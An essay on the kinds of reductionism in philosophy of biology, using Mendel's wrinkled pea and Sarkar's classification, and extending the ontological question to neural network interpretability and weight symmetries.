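# Ontological, Methodological and Epistemic Reductionism in Genetics and Neural Network Interpretability

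## The three claims and the terms of genetics and interpretability

Reductionism is a group of claims about wholes and their parts. In biology, a reductionist might hold that an organism consists only of molecules, that biologists should study organisms by studying their molecules, or that knowledge of the molecules explains what biologists know about organisms. These claims are distinct, but arguments for and against reductionism often mix them, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reductionism in Biology* (2008) points out. Philosophers of biology distinguished them in a long debate over whether the genetics that began with Gregor Mendel's peas reduces to molecular biology. People who study the internal workings of artificial neural networks, the systems behind modern AI, now argue about reductionism too.

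One of the traits Mendel studied is a good first case because biologists can trace it most of the way from the DNA to the seed's appearance.

### The wrinkled pea

In the 1860s Mendel crossed round-seeded pea plants with wrinkled-seeded ones, and all the resulting seeds were round. According to UEFAP's *The Laws of Heredity*, he then grew those seeds, let the plants pollinate themselves, and counted 5,474 round seeds and 1,850 wrinkled ones, a ratio of 2.96 to 1. Mendel concluded that each plant has two copies of a hereditary "factor", one from each parent.

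Geneticists now call the factor a *gene*. A gene is a stretch of DNA at a fixed place (a *locus*) on a chromosome, and it usually carries the instructions for making a protein. The different versions of a gene are its *alleles*, and the two that matter here are R and r. A pea's *genotype* is the pair of alleles it has (RR, Rr or rr). Its *phenotype* is the observable trait, here round or wrinkled. Both RR and Rr peas are round, and only rr peas are wrinkled. R is called *dominant* over r, and r *recessive*, simply because an Rr pea has the same phenotype as an RR pea. An Rr plant passes on R half the time and r half the time, so when it self-pollinates, its offspring are RR, Rr and rr in the proportions 1:2:1. Three in four are therefore round, which explains Mendel's ratio.

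Everything in the last two paragraphs except the mention of DNA and protein is *classical genetics*, the study of how genes and traits pass from one generation to the next. LibreTexts' *Gene Segregation and Genetic Recombination* also calls it "transmission" or "Mendelian" genetics. Its evidence comes from crossing organisms and counting the offspring with each trait, and Mendel worked without knowing what a gene physically is. *Molecular genetics* studies what genes are made of and how they act chemically.

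In 1990, Bhattacharyya and colleagues at the John Innes Centre, a plant research institute in Norwich, cloned the wrinkled-pea gene (they isolated its DNA and copied it). Iowa State University's *Molecular basis of two traits studied by Mendel* (2023) summarises their findings. The gene encodes starch-branching enzyme isoform I, or SBEI (isoforms are variants of the same enzyme). In the r allele, an extra piece of DNA about 800 base pairs long interrupts the code for the enzyme. This piece resembles a transposon, a type of DNA that can move from one place in the genome to another. *Genomic and genetic insights into Mendel's pea genes* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) confirmed the gene and gives the full sequence of the insertion, which is near the end of the coding sequence. The protein predicted from the r allele lacks its normal tail, and developing wrinkled peas show no detectable SBEI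 activity.

A pea seed stores glucose as starch, which comes in an unbranched form (amylose) and a branched form (amylopectin). SBEI turns the one into the other. Smith (1988), in *Major differences in isoforms of starch-branching enzyme between developing embryos*, collected typical figures for mature seeds:

| | Round seeds | Wrinkled seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Starch, share of dry weight | 50% | 30% |
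| Amylopectin, share of starch | 60–70% | 30% |
| Sucrose, share of dry weight | 5–6% | 10% |
| Lipid (fat), share of dry weight | 2–3% | 5% |

The sugar leads to the wrinkles. It draws extra water into the developing seed by osmosis, and the seed swells. When the seed dries, it loses more water and shrinks unevenly, whereas a round seed shrinks evenly (Jones & Bartlett Learning).

When Smith wrote, some steps in this explanation were better supported than others. Less branching plausibly means less starch, because the enzyme that builds starch adds glucose to the ends of chains, and a branched molecule has more ends. The rise in sucrose was harder to explain. One of the steps between sucrose and starch may be irreversible in a living seed. If so, Smith noted, it is not obvious how a block after that step could make sucrose accumulate.

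According to a Macmillan genetics textbook, one working copy keeps the seed round because a single R allele yields enough SBEI to make branched starch. Smith measured the enzyme in RR and rr embryos but not in Rr ones, so her figures don't show how much is enough. The r allele is recessive because the seed can get by on the enzyme that one good copy supplies, not because of anything about the allele alone. If a pea needed the output of both copies to stay round, the same insertion would not be recessive.

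The explanation also moves between *levels of organization*, where the things at one level make up the things at the next. DNA, enzymes and sugars are molecules, molecules make up cells, and cells make up the seed that Mendel could see.

### Three questions about one pea

Take a single wrinkled pea. Is its r allele anything over and above a certain stretch of DNA? Was cloning the gene the best way to study the trait? And does the molecular account explain dominance in general, or only why this one trait is recessive? Each question goes with a different claim, and philosophers of biology, Sahotra Sarkar among them, have given the claims separate names:

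- *Ontological reductionism* is the claim that each particular whole consists of nothing but its parts and their interactions.
- *Methodological reductionism* is the advice that a system is best investigated by studying its lowest-level parts.
- *Epistemic reductionism* is the claim that knowledge about wholes can be derived from, or explained by, knowledge about parts.

The ontological claim is little disputed. The r allele in this pea is a stretch of DNA with an insertion, and no biologist thinks that some further ingredient makes it an allele for wrinkling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this view as the default among biologists and philosophers today.

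This claim is about particular peas, however, and it becomes less simple when "wrinkled" refers to a kind of pea. In *Genetic Variation Controlling Wrinkled Seed Phenotypes in Pisum*, Rayner, Moreau and colleagues (2017) screened 2,792 lines of peas from the John Innes collection. After correcting errors in the records and tests, they found 15 wrinkled lines without the insertion. Thirteen had a deletion of nine base pairs in a gene for another enzyme of starch synthesis. The other two had neither mutation, and in the one they studied closely, the wrinkling depended on the mother plant's genes, through the seed coat, and on the growing conditions. All these peas consist of molecules, but no single molecular arrangement is common to all wrinkled peas.

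Whether cloning was the best method is more debatable, and the order of events matters. Breeders had noticed that wrinkled peas are sweeter and round peas starchier, as the John Innes Centre's *Unravelling the riddle of round and wrinkled pea seeds* recounts. In the 1980s, researchers at the centre started to look for the biochemical difference. Others had already reported up to twelve times less branching enzyme in a wrinkled variety than in a round one, but those varieties differed in many genes, so R might not have caused the gap in enzyme levels. Smith therefore used lines that were essentially identical except at that locus. She purified the branching enzyme from both and found two isoforms in the round peas but only one in the wrinkled peas. To check that something in wrinkled embryos was not destroying the other isoform during extraction, she purified the enzyme from a mixture of round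 and wrinkled embryos, and the proteins that wrinkled peas lack were still there.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues then cloned the gene, using an antibody against the enzyme to find it in a library of DNA copies, and showed that a difference in the DNA was inherited together with the R locus. The work went from the trait to the enzyme to the gene, and a classical step linked the gene to Mendel's trait. Without the crosses and the sweet taste, the researchers would have had little reason to pick this enzyme. But the molecular work revealed what the r allele was, which well over a century of breeding had not done. Both approaches are still needed in whole-genome studies. Feng and colleagues sequenced 697 pea lines, but they still had to record which lines had round seeds and which had wrinkled ones before they could look for the DNA behind the difference.

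The molecular account explains why Rr peas are round, but it is much less clear that it explains dominance itself. The definition of dominance compares phenotypes and does not mention enzymes. As Macmillan's *Additional Factors at a Single Locus Can Affect the Results* points out about dominance generally, the classification can also change with the level at which one observes the phenotype. Suppose Rr embryos had half as much SBEI as RR embryos. R would then be completely dominant for seed shape but only incompletely dominant for the amount of enzyme, with the same two alleles in the same seed. Geneticists have proposed general accounts of dominance, but nobody could derive one from the sequence of this gene.

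Smith's paper also shows how knowledge of a part can mislead. Wrinkled peas make less branched starch than round peas, even though the isoform they keep was about 13 times better at branching amylose in the test tube than the isoform they lack. Someone who had only the test-tube result would have predicted the opposite. Smith suggested that the two isoforms have different roles when a living seed builds its starch grains. The example shows that a researcher with a purified enzyme can derive far less than someone with complete knowledge could. It does not refute epistemic reductionism, since a fuller account of the molecules might well give the right answer.

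### The parts of a neural network

An artificial *neural network* is a program that turns an input, such as a text or an image, into an output by passing numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. The basic unit, or neuron, takes numbers $x_1, \dots, x_n$ from earlier units and computes

$$a = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

where $f$ is a simple fixed function. The multipliers $w_1, \dots, w_n$ are *weights*. Training sets them, along with the constant $b$, and in ordinary use they then stay put. The result $a$ is the neuron's *activation*, which changes with every input. A large network has billions of weights, and no programmer chose any of them by hand. As Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, put it, developers design the training process, and in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms that come out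 of it. Interpretability is the attempt to understand them.

Researchers also describe networks in terms of larger units. A *feature* is a property of the input that some pattern of activations represents, such as a passage being in French. A *circuit* is a subset of the network's components and connections that researchers think carries out a particular behaviour. They often test this with *ablation*, which means disabling a component, for example by setting its activation to zero or to its average, and observing the effect on the output.

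The r insertion is close to a natural ablation because it removes one enzyme, SBEI, and leaves the rest of the pea to develop without it. Ablations need careful interpretation, however. The loss of SBEI changes the seed's starch, sugar, fat and protein as well as its shape, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the enzyme's function is to keep peas round.

*Bottom-up interpretability*, or reverse engineering, starts from the components. In Sharkey and colleagues' account, researchers split the network into simpler parts, form hypotheses about what each part does and how the parts interact, and test them. If a test fails, they revise the hypotheses or split the network differently. One success that Sharkey and colleagues cite is the reverse engineering of a small network that had learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, on which 9 plus 5 makes 2. The network used a method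 based on Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves, whereas a person would add and carry. Researchers worked this out only afterwards, and they probably couldn't have known to look for it in advance.

*Top-down interpretability* starts from a concept or a behaviour and looks for the patterns of activity that correspond to it. For example, a researcher might collect true and false statements and search for a pattern of activations that separates them. Sharkey and colleagues call this "concept-based" interpretability and count it as mechanistic, but many people reserve "mechanistic" for bottom-up work.

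A biologist studying a pea from the bottom up can start with its molecules and cells, which have fairly clear boundaries. The parts of a neural network are harder to identify. Many single neurons, the obvious candidates, are *polysemantic*, which means that they respond to several unrelated kinds of thing. Attention heads, the components of a language model that move information between positions in a text, have the same problem. Whole layers seem too coarse, and some features may stretch across more than one. Much bottom-up research therefore goes into finding the right parts before anyone can describe what they do.

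Interpretability researchers argue about reductionism because they can read every weight and activation of a network but, in most cases, still cannot explain what it does. Missing measurements of the parts cannot be the reason. They disagree about whether to look for an explanation by working up from the parts, and about whether a complete account of the parts, if they had one, would amount to understanding the network.

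## How philosophers of biology have classified reductionism

Philosophers of biology have long agreed that "reductionism" covers several claims, but they disagree about how to classify them and sometimes use the same label for different claims. "Explanatory reductionism" causes the most confusion, because some authors use it for a claim about what molecules explain and others use it for advice about how to do research.

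### Four classifications

According to *An Ontic Account of Explanatory Reduction in Biology* (Kaiser, 2012), the evolutionary biologist Francisco Ayala was the first in the debate to classify reductionism explicitly. He separated an ontological, a methodological and an epistemological domain in his introduction to a 1974 volume he edited with the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky, and he restated the classification in 1987. His ontological and methodological claims closely match those defined earlier. His epistemological claim was that the laws and theories of biology follow as special cases from those of physics and chemistry.

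The separation was useful because it let Ayala express a position that a plain "yes" or "no" to reductionism could not. He accepted the ontological claim, but he accepted the methodological one only in a moderate form, in which researchers alternate between taking organisms apart and putting the results back together. He doubted that anyone would ever derive all of biology from physics, although he counted some of genetics as already reduced to molecular biology.

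As Kaiser points out, Ayala put explanation under "methodological" in 1974 rather than giving it a domain of its own. Methodological reductionists, in his sense, look for explanations in lower-level processes, ultimately those of atoms and molecules. His epistemological domain covered only the derivation of theories. This was normal at the time. The philosopher Ernest Nagel, whose 1961 account of reduction dominated the debate, took explaining something to mean deducing it from laws, which left little need for a separate category of reductive explanations that involve no such deduction.

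In 1982, the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr introduced the terms constitutive, explanatory and theory reductionism. Sarkar (1998) defines them in *Reductionism and Functional Explanation in Molecular Biology*. Constitutive reductionism requires only that biological processes are consistent with physical law, so in effect it rules out only vitalism, the view that special non-physical forces govern living things. Explanatory reductionism requires that underlying physical and chemical processes explain the biological ones. Theory reductionism is about a relation between whole theories.

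Mayr's list contains no advice about research. Kaiser notes that Mayr, a self-declared anti-reductionist, called the practice of taking systems apart "analysis" rather than reductionism, and rated it among the most successful methods in science.

In 1992, Sahotra Sarkar used Mayr's labels to sort the models of reduction that other philosophers had proposed. He classified Kenneth Schaffner's model, in which one deduces a biological theory from a physical or chemical one, as theory reductionism. He classified William Wimsatt's, which concerns the mechanisms behind a biological phenomenon, as explanatory reductionism. He classified Alexander Rosenberg's view as constitutive reductionism because Rosenberg had argued only for supervenience (no biological difference without a physical one).

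This classification mattered to the dispute over genetics. David Hull and Philip Kitcher, the most influential critics of reductionism in that dispute, had objected that genetics and molecular biology lack the kind of theories that deduction requires. Sarkar replied that this objection applies only to theory reductionism. Someone can accept it and still hold that molecules explain inheritance, as long as they make no claim about deducing theories.

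Sarkar's 1992 categories have no separate place for method either, because he treated research strategy as a second distinction that cuts across the other three. Any model of reduction can be read as describing what scientists are trying to do or the explanations they end up with, and these can differ because strategies can fail. The physicist Max Delbrück, for example, guided research on viruses that infect bacteria in the hope of finding biological phenomena that ordinary physics and chemistry could not explain, but he found none. In the 1950s, theorists tried to work out the genetic code from assumptions about efficient information storage, with little regard for chemistry, and they failed too. Neither strategy was reductionist, yet molecular biology went on to produce many physical and chemical explanations.

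The division most readers meet today comes from Ingo Brigandt and Alan Love's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. They distinguish ontological, methodological and epistemic reduction, and split the epistemic kind into theory reduction and explanatory reduction. They cite Sarkar's 1992 paper for the threefold division, but this is slightly misleading because the three headings are essentially Ayala's. Sarkar's paper has no methodological category, and two of its categories correspond to Brigandt and Love's two forms of epistemic reduction.

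Other philosophers classify reductionism differently. Kaiser treats methodological reduction as a kind of epistemic reduction, on the grounds that knowing how to investigate something is part of a science's knowledge. Hüttemann and Love, in *Reduction*, also class methodological reduction as epistemological, and they call ontological reduction "metaphysical". Caponi (2014), in *Esboço de uma taxonomia dos empreendimentos reducionistas*, lists the usual three types as ontological (or constitutive), theoretical (or epistemological), and explanatory (or methodological). The third type merges explanatory and methodological reduction, which Sarkar took care to separate.

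| | What wholes consist of | How to do research | What explains wholes | Whether one theory follows from another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ayala (1974) | Ontological | Methodological | Methodological | Epistemological |
| Mayr (1982) | Constitutive | No category | Explanatory | Theory |
| Sarkar (1992) | Constitutive | No category (a separate distinction) | Explanatory | Theory |
| Brigandt and Love | Ontological | Methodological | Epistemic (explanatory) | Epistemic (theory) |
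| Kaiser | Ontological | Epistemic (methodological) | Epistemic (explanatory) | Epistemic (theory) |
| Caponi, on the usual usage | Ontological or constitutive | Explanatory or methodological | Explanatory or methodological | Theoretical or epistemological |

"Explanatory" and "methodological" reductionism are not synonyms, because a case can fit one and not the other. The wrinkled pea fits explanatory reductionism in Sarkar's sense, since a missing enzyme explains the shape of the seed. But it doesn't fit a methodological reductionism that starts with the molecules, because the researchers started from the trait and worked down to the gene.

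### Sarkar's three criteria

In his 1998 book *Genetics and Reductionism*, Sarkar concentrated on explanatory reduction and asked what makes an explanation reductive. He thought earlier philosophers had spent too long on formal questions, such as whether one set of statements follows logically from another. He used the term "substantive" for questions about what an explanation assumes. In the chapter *Types of reduction*, he asked two such questions, about how the scientist represents the system and what must be true of the objects and their interactions for the explanation to work.

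He proposed three criteria, which Kaiser quotes in full:

1. *Fundamentalism.* The explanation draws on factors from a different realm than the system as represented, and the feature to be explained results only from the rules of that realm. Sarkar calls it the F-realm, F for "fundamental".
2. *Abstract hierarchy.* The scientist represents the system as a set of levels, and the explanation refers only to properties of things at the lower levels. There must be some independent reason for ranking the levels this way, so that nobody can invent a hierarchy just to make one explanation come out reductive.
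3. *Spatial hierarchy.* The levels are levels in physical space. Things at the lower levels are literally parts of things at the higher ones.

Sarkar used these criteria to distinguish five types of reduction, and the number is easy to check. Three yes-or-no criteria allow eight combinations. A spatial hierarchy is a special case of an abstract one, so the two combinations with a spatial hierarchy but no abstract hierarchy are impossible. A third combination meets no criterion at all and isn't a reduction. Five are left:

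| Type | Fundamentalism | Abstract hierarchy | Spatial hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak reduction | Yes | No | No |
| Abstract hierarchical reduction | Yes | Yes | No |
| Strong reduction | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hierarchy without fundamentalism | No | Yes | No |
| Spatial hierarchy without fundamentalism | No | Yes | Yes |

Sarkar relies on the first three types, which he letters (a), (c) and (e). By elimination, the last two rows should be his (b) and (d). However, Kaiser reads him as making fundamentalism necessary for any reduction, and on a strict version of that reading only three types count as reductions. The two accounts would be consistent if, in (b) and (d), the rules of the lower realm explained most but not quite all of the behavior in question. The discrepancy matters little, since the three types he relies on in his book meet fundamentalism anyway.

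**Weak reduction: heritability analysis.** The heritability of a trait is the share of its variation in a population that is due to variation in genes:

$$H^2 = \frac{V_G}{V_P}$$

Here $V_P$ is the total variance of the trait and $V_G$ is the part that comes from genetic differences. Researchers estimate $V_G$ from how closely relatives of different degrees resemble one another. If the variance in seed weight across a field of peas is 10 units, and genetic differences account for 6 of them, the heritability is 0.6. Researchers cannot tell from this figure how many genes are involved or where they are. An article in Discover magazine calls heritability a "gene blind" summary.

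Heritability also describes a population, not any one plant. In a field of genetically identical rr peas, the r allele makes the seeds wrinkled, yet the heritability of seed shape is zero because any variation must come from the environment.

Heritability analysis is a weak reduction because it traces a trait to the genotype but, as Sarkar puts it in the chapter *Reduction and molecular biology*, assumes no structure for the genotype. In another chapter of the same book, *Reduction and classical genetics*, he remarks that genetics would be in "a sorry state" if this were its only way to explain things.

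**Linkage analysis as abstract hierarchical reduction.** Classical geneticists have a better technique, linkage analysis, which uses known rules about how genes pass from parent to offspring. When a plant makes pollen or egg cells, its paired chromosomes swap segments, which can separate alleles that were on the same chromosome. The further apart two loci are on a chromosome, the more likely a swap is to separate their alleles. The main quantity in linkage analysis is the *recombination fraction* θ, the probability that the alleles at two given loci are separated in this way (Teare and Barrett, 2005).

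Suppose that a plant received alleles A and B together from one parent and a and b together from the other. A geneticist crosses it with a plant that has only a and b, so that the traits of each seedling reveal which alleles the first plant passed on. Of 200 seedlings, 90 received AB, 90 received ab, 10 received Ab and 10 received aB. The last 20 have new combinations, so

$$\theta = \frac{10 + 10}{200} = 0.1$$

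If the loci were on different chromosomes, each combination would appear about 50 times and θ would be about 0.5. So these two loci are linked and fairly close together. If the position of A is known, the geneticist now has a rough position for B.

The hierarchy in this kind of explanation runs from alleles to loci to linkage groups (sets of loci that tend to be inherited together), with the organism's traits at the top. Geneticists can use it without knowing what genes are made of. According to Kaiser, Sarkar doesn't consider the hierarchy spatial because classical explanations don't represent it that way, even though part of it could be described spatially, since loci are places on chromosomes.

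Linkage analysis also depends on simplifying assumptions, such as complete *penetrance*, which means that everyone with the relevant genotype shows the trait. When the data don't fit, a researcher can suppose that penetrance is incomplete, or that the gene's effects vary from person to person. Sometimes that is true, but Francese and Folguera (2021), in *La propuesta sarkariana y el reduccionismo genético-molecular*, report Sarkar's worry that such adjustments can support spurious explanations, especially for complex human conditions such as schizophrenia and depression.

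Sarkar's example of **strong reduction**, which he also calls "physical reduction", is the *lac* operon, a group of genes that lets the bacterium *E. coli* digest the sugar lactose. Without lactose, a protein called a repressor sits on the DNA next to these genes and keeps them largely switched off. When lactose arrives, the cell converts some of it into a related sugar, which binds to the repressor and makes it release the DNA. The cell then starts to produce the enzymes it needs to digest lactose. This molecular mechanism explains the cell's behaviour, and it involves only physical parts of the cell and molecules inside it.

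Even here he did not require a derivation from fundamental physics. He thought it tempting to take quantum mechanics as the F-realm, but molecular biologists often need only much rougher models that treat atoms as hard spheres with definite surfaces.

Explanations of the wrinkled pea fall under two of these types. Mendel explained his ratio of round to wrinkled seeds by pairs of alleles and the rule for passing them on, which is an abstract hierarchical reduction. The later explanation, based on a missing enzyme and excess sugar, is a strong reduction. Classical genetics therefore offers reductive explanations of its own, whether or not it reduces to molecular biology, and the older classifications made that easy to miss.

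### Objections to Sarkar's scheme

Sarkar warned against treating the success of one type of reduction as evidence for another. He thought advocates of the Human Genome Project had done this by using the achievements of molecular biology, which are mainly achievements of physical reduction, to support the claim that genes explain human traits in general. But an account of how a cell's molecules work gives DNA no priority over the cell's other molecules.

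Francese and Folguera accept the criteria but doubt that the two reductionisms can be separated so neatly in practice. Many biologists treat the classical gene (whatever makes the difference between round and wrinkled) and the molecular gene (a stretch of DNA) as one thing. Sarkar calls this a confusion. Francese and Folguera regard it as a widespread approach in its own right, "genetic-molecular reductionism", and argue that it works well in some cases and badly in others. It does little harm when applied to sickle-cell anaemia, where a single mutation accounts for the condition, but may do a lot of harm when applied to depression. They seem right about what biologists do, but this doesn't undermine Sarkar's warning, because biologists still have to check whether the approach works for the disease they are studying.

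Kaiser's most serious objection is that Sarkar's fundamentalism criterion is too permissive. Every explanation treats some factors as relevant and ignores the rest, and Sarkar says so little about what makes a realm fundamental that almost any explanation could meet the criterion, including ones that nobody would call reductive. If Kaiser is right, weak reduction is not really a kind of reduction, and only the two hierarchical types are left. She also objects that Sarkar mostly applies the spatial criterion to molecules, since a physiologist who explains a kidney in terms of its tissues and cells is also explaining a whole by its parts.

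### Are three kinds too few?

Caponi argues that the threefold division can obscure what people are arguing about. He proposes five kinds of reductionist project instead, by expanding a later classification by Wimsatt and Sarkar:

- *Theoretical, within a level*: one theory absorbs another about the same level of things, as relativity absorbed classical physics.
- *Factorial, within a level*: one set of causes gets all the credit, as when someone explains inheritance by genes alone.
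- *Theoretical, between levels*: a theory of more basic phenomena absorbs a higher-level one. His example is an extended thermodynamics that takes over the theory of evolution.
- *Case by case, between levels*: scientists explain one fact after another in lower-level terms, with no takeover of a theory. The spread of molecular explanations through biology is an example.
- *Compositional*: the properties of a whole result from those of its parts, as with a piece of gold and its atoms.

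Caponi does not say that all these projects can succeed. His point is that people call all of them "reductionist".

The factorial kind is the strongest part of his case. The biologist Henri Atlan attacks the idea that everything is genetic, yet his own explanations are entirely molecular. He objects to singling out one sort of molecule and ignoring the others, not to the claims that organisms consist of molecules or that molecules explain inheritance. None of the three standard claims captures that dispute, because genes and the molecules Atlan wants to add are all parts of the organism.

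Caponi also notes that ontological reductionism need not be about physics. Some social scientists hold that nothing happens in a society unless individuals act, and that social explanations should therefore refer to individuals. They are reductionists about societies even if they have no opinion on whether neurons explain what individuals do. Brigandt and Love's definition mentions only molecules, so it doesn't cover this case, but it would if it referred to wholes and parts in general.

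Hüttemann and Love go further, arguing that no single notion of reduction fits all of science and recommending that philosophers drop the contrast between "reductionist" and "anti-reductionist". Their examples include protein folding. A protein is a chain of amino acids folded into a particular shape. Its composition can be reduced to its amino acids, since it is made up of them. It is less clear that the chain folds into that shape purely because of its amino acids, since many newly made chains need help from other proteins that have already folded. Even "explanatory reduction" can therefore both succeed and fail for the same molecule, depending on what one wants to explain.

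These are good reasons to treat the threefold division as incomplete, but not to give it up. Brigandt and Love, whose encyclopedia entry made it standard, claim only that there are "at least" three types. Hüttemann and Love start from a "coarse-grained" scheme before making finer distinctions. Most of those distinctions also fit inside the threefold division. Sarkar's types are all types of explanatory reduction, and the protein example depends on the difference between two things a biologist might want to explain. Atlan's quarrel is an exception and needs its own name.

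The three claims are worth distinguishing because different evidence bears on each. Chemical analysis can show what an organism consists of. The record of research programmes, including Delbrück's, is evidence about which strategies succeed. Neither kind of evidence settles whether a particular explanation works. To judge that, one has to go through the explanation step by step.

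## The ontological claim: a whole is nothing but its parts

The ontological claim is the least disputed of the three, mainly because philosophers of biology usually mean a modest version of it. Someone can accept a weaker version and reject a stronger one.

### Supervenience, tokens and types

The weakest version of this claim is *supervenience*. One set of properties supervenes on another if two things cannot differ in the first without differing in the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) gives the example of a forger who copies an El Greco landscape molecule for molecule. The copy must have the same colours and shapes as the original, because those cannot change unless the pigment does. So they supervene on the pigment's molecules.

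But supervenience is only a pattern of variation. In metals, a law of physics ties electrical conductivity to thermal conductivity, so each supervenes on the other, yet neither consists of the other. Even a follower of Descartes, who thinks that minds are not physical, can accept that they supervene on brains if laws of nature link the two. This is a good reason not to call supervenience alone "reductionism", and according to Kaiser most philosophers of biology don't.

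They add a claim about particular things (*tokens*) rather than kinds (*types*). The string "1 1 2", for example, contains three tokens but only two types of numeral. *Token identity* is the claim that each particular biological thing or event is identical to a particular physical one. In Kaiser's example, the gene for red eyes in one fruit fly is a particular strand of DNA with a particular sequence. *Type identity* is the much stronger claim that the kind "classical gene" is the same as some molecular kind, such as DNA strands with certain further features yet to be specified.

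"Identical" may be too strong even for tokens. A red blood cell remains the same cell while constantly exchanging water with the blood around it, but a collection of molecules that loses some of its members becomes a different collection. This is a reason to say that the molecules *constitute* the cell rather than that they are identical to it. Kaiser finds that philosophers of biology have mostly left the question open. "Nothing but" fits either reading, since on both the cell has no ingredient besides its molecules.

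Most philosophers of mind use "reduction" more narrowly, to mean only type identity. They therefore call someone a "non-reductive physicalist" if she thinks that each particular pain is a brain event but that pain in general is not one kind of brain event. If she held the same view about genes, philosophers of biology would call her an ontological reductionist. Kaiser traces the narrower usage to Nagel's model of reduction, which requires principles that connect the terms of two theories. Philosophers commonly took these principles to be identities between types.

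| Version | Applied to wrinkled peas | In philosophy of biology | In philosophy of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervenience alone | Two peas cannot differ in shape without some physical difference | Accepted, but not usually called reduction | Not called reduction |
| Token identity or constitution | This wrinkled pea is nothing but these molecules and their interactions | Accepted and called reduction | Widely accepted, but called non-reductive |
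| Type identity | Being wrinkled is the same thing as having one particular molecular arrangement | Rejected | Called reduction, and mostly rejected |

Type identity is unpopular in both fields because of *multiple realization*, in which different lower-level arrangements produce the same higher-level kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* credits the argument to Hilary Putnam, who pointed out in 1967 that mammals, birds and octopuses all seem to feel pain, although their nervous systems differ greatly. If they do, pain is not identical to any one kind of brain state. Wrinkled peas are a less speculative example, since some have the insertion and others have a deletion in a different gene.

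One good reply for defenders of type identity is David Lewis's argument that an identity can hold within a limited domain. "The winning lottery number is 03" and "the winning lottery number is 61" can both be true if one is about this week and the other about last week. Similarly, pain could be one thing in humans and another in molluscs. Physicists already treat temperature this way, identifying it with the mean kinetic energy of the molecules in a gas but with something different in a solid or a plasma. Wrinkledness could then be one molecular condition in peas with the insertion and another in peas with the deletion. This works, but the claim gets closer to token identity as the domains become narrower.

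Lawrence Shapiro questioned whether the differences are large enough to matter. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one pull corks in the same way, so in his view they aren't two realizations of a corkscrew. By that test, the insertion and the deletion might count as a single realization, since both disrupt an enzyme of starch synthesis. But wrinkling in one line depended on the mother plant and the growing conditions. A molecular description broad enough to cover that line too might amount to little more than "whatever makes a pea wrinkle".

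### What it would take to deny the claim

A biologist who denied even the token version would have to hold that there is more to an organism than molecules and their interactions. Vitalists held this, and biologists were still arguing about it in the early twentieth century, especially over how embryos develop. If vitalism were true of peas, the starch, sugar and water in a growing seed would at some point behave in ways that no chemistry could explain.

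Nobody has found such behaviour, though some, including Delbrück, have looked. Biologists no longer treat a gap in a chemical explanation as evidence of something non-chemical. When Smith could not see how a missing enzyme made sucrose build up in wrinkled peas, the obvious response was to look for more chemistry. The evidence against vitalism is a long record of such gaps closing, which is about as strong as evidence of this kind gets, though it is not a proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes vitalism as "largely of historical interest".

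The case for neural networks doesn't depend on a record like that, because people build networks out of known parts. A network's output is fixed by

$$\text{output} = F(\text{architecture}, \text{weights}, \text{input}, \text{random numbers})$$

where the architecture is the plan of which units connect to which. The random numbers are there because a language model computes a probability for each possible next word, and the program then usually draws one by a kind of lottery. If the same numbers come up in the lottery, the same word comes out.

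In practice, two runs can still differ. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, lists rounding among the causes. Computers store most decimals only approximately, so the order of operations matters. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. A chip that does many additions in parallel may not always do them in the same order, and a tiny discrepancy can occasionally change which word the model outputs. But this is still a difference in the parts. For the formula to be exactly true, $F$ has to include how the hardware does its sums.

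Havlík also cites a finding that changing a single weight by about $10^{-10}$ before training can alter the resulting network as much as starting from entirely new weights. This sensitivity makes it hard to predict which network a training run will produce, but it is not evidence that the finished network contains anything besides its parts.

### One function, many sets of weights

Type identity fails for networks too, and a very small one is enough to show it. Take a network with one input $x$ and three hidden units:

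$$y = v_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1x) + v_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_2x) + v_3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_3x)$$

ReLU, a common choice for the simple function inside a neuron, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Let the incoming weights $w$ be 1, 2 and −1, and the outgoing weights $v$ be 3, 1 and 2. For $x = 2$, the three units contribute 6, 4 and 0, so $y = 10$. The network computes $5x$ when $x$ is positive and $-2x$ when $x$ is negative.

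The units have no natural order, since $y$ is just their sum. If each unit keeps its own pair of weights, one can list the three units in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways, which gives six different settings of the weights for the same function. Rescaling gives infinitely many more. Multiply a unit's incoming weight by any positive number $c$ and divide its outgoing weight by $c$, and its contribution does not change:

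$$\frac{v}{c}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(cwx) = \frac{v}{c}\,c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(wx) = v\,\mathrm{ReLU}(wx)$$

A negative $c$ would not work, because the unit would then respond to the opposite inputs.

| Setting | $w_1, w_2, w_3$ | $v_1, v_2, v_3$ | $y$ at $x=2$ | $y$ at $x=-1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, 2, −1 | 3, 1, 2 | 10 | 2 |
| Units 1 and 3 swapped | −1, 2, 1 | 2, 1, 3 | 10 | 2 |
| Unit 1 rescaled, $c = 10$ | 10, 2, −1 | 0.3, 1, 2 | 10 | 2 |
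| Work shared differently | 1, 2, −1 | 1, 2, 2 | 10 | 2 |

These *symmetries* extend beyond toy examples. In *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) show that larger networks inherit the symmetries of the smaller ones inside them. They also describe others in transformers, the architecture behind most language models. For instance, an attention head scores how relevant one position in a text is to another by multiplying the results of two tables of weights. One can transform the first table and make a compensating change to the second without changing any score.

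Following Shapiro's corkscrew example, one could object that the six orderings may be one realization written in six ways, since swapping two units is hardly more than renaming them. A defender of type identity could then identify the function with a whole family of settings that symmetries connect. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) does something similar in mathematics, treating all the settings in such a family as a single point.

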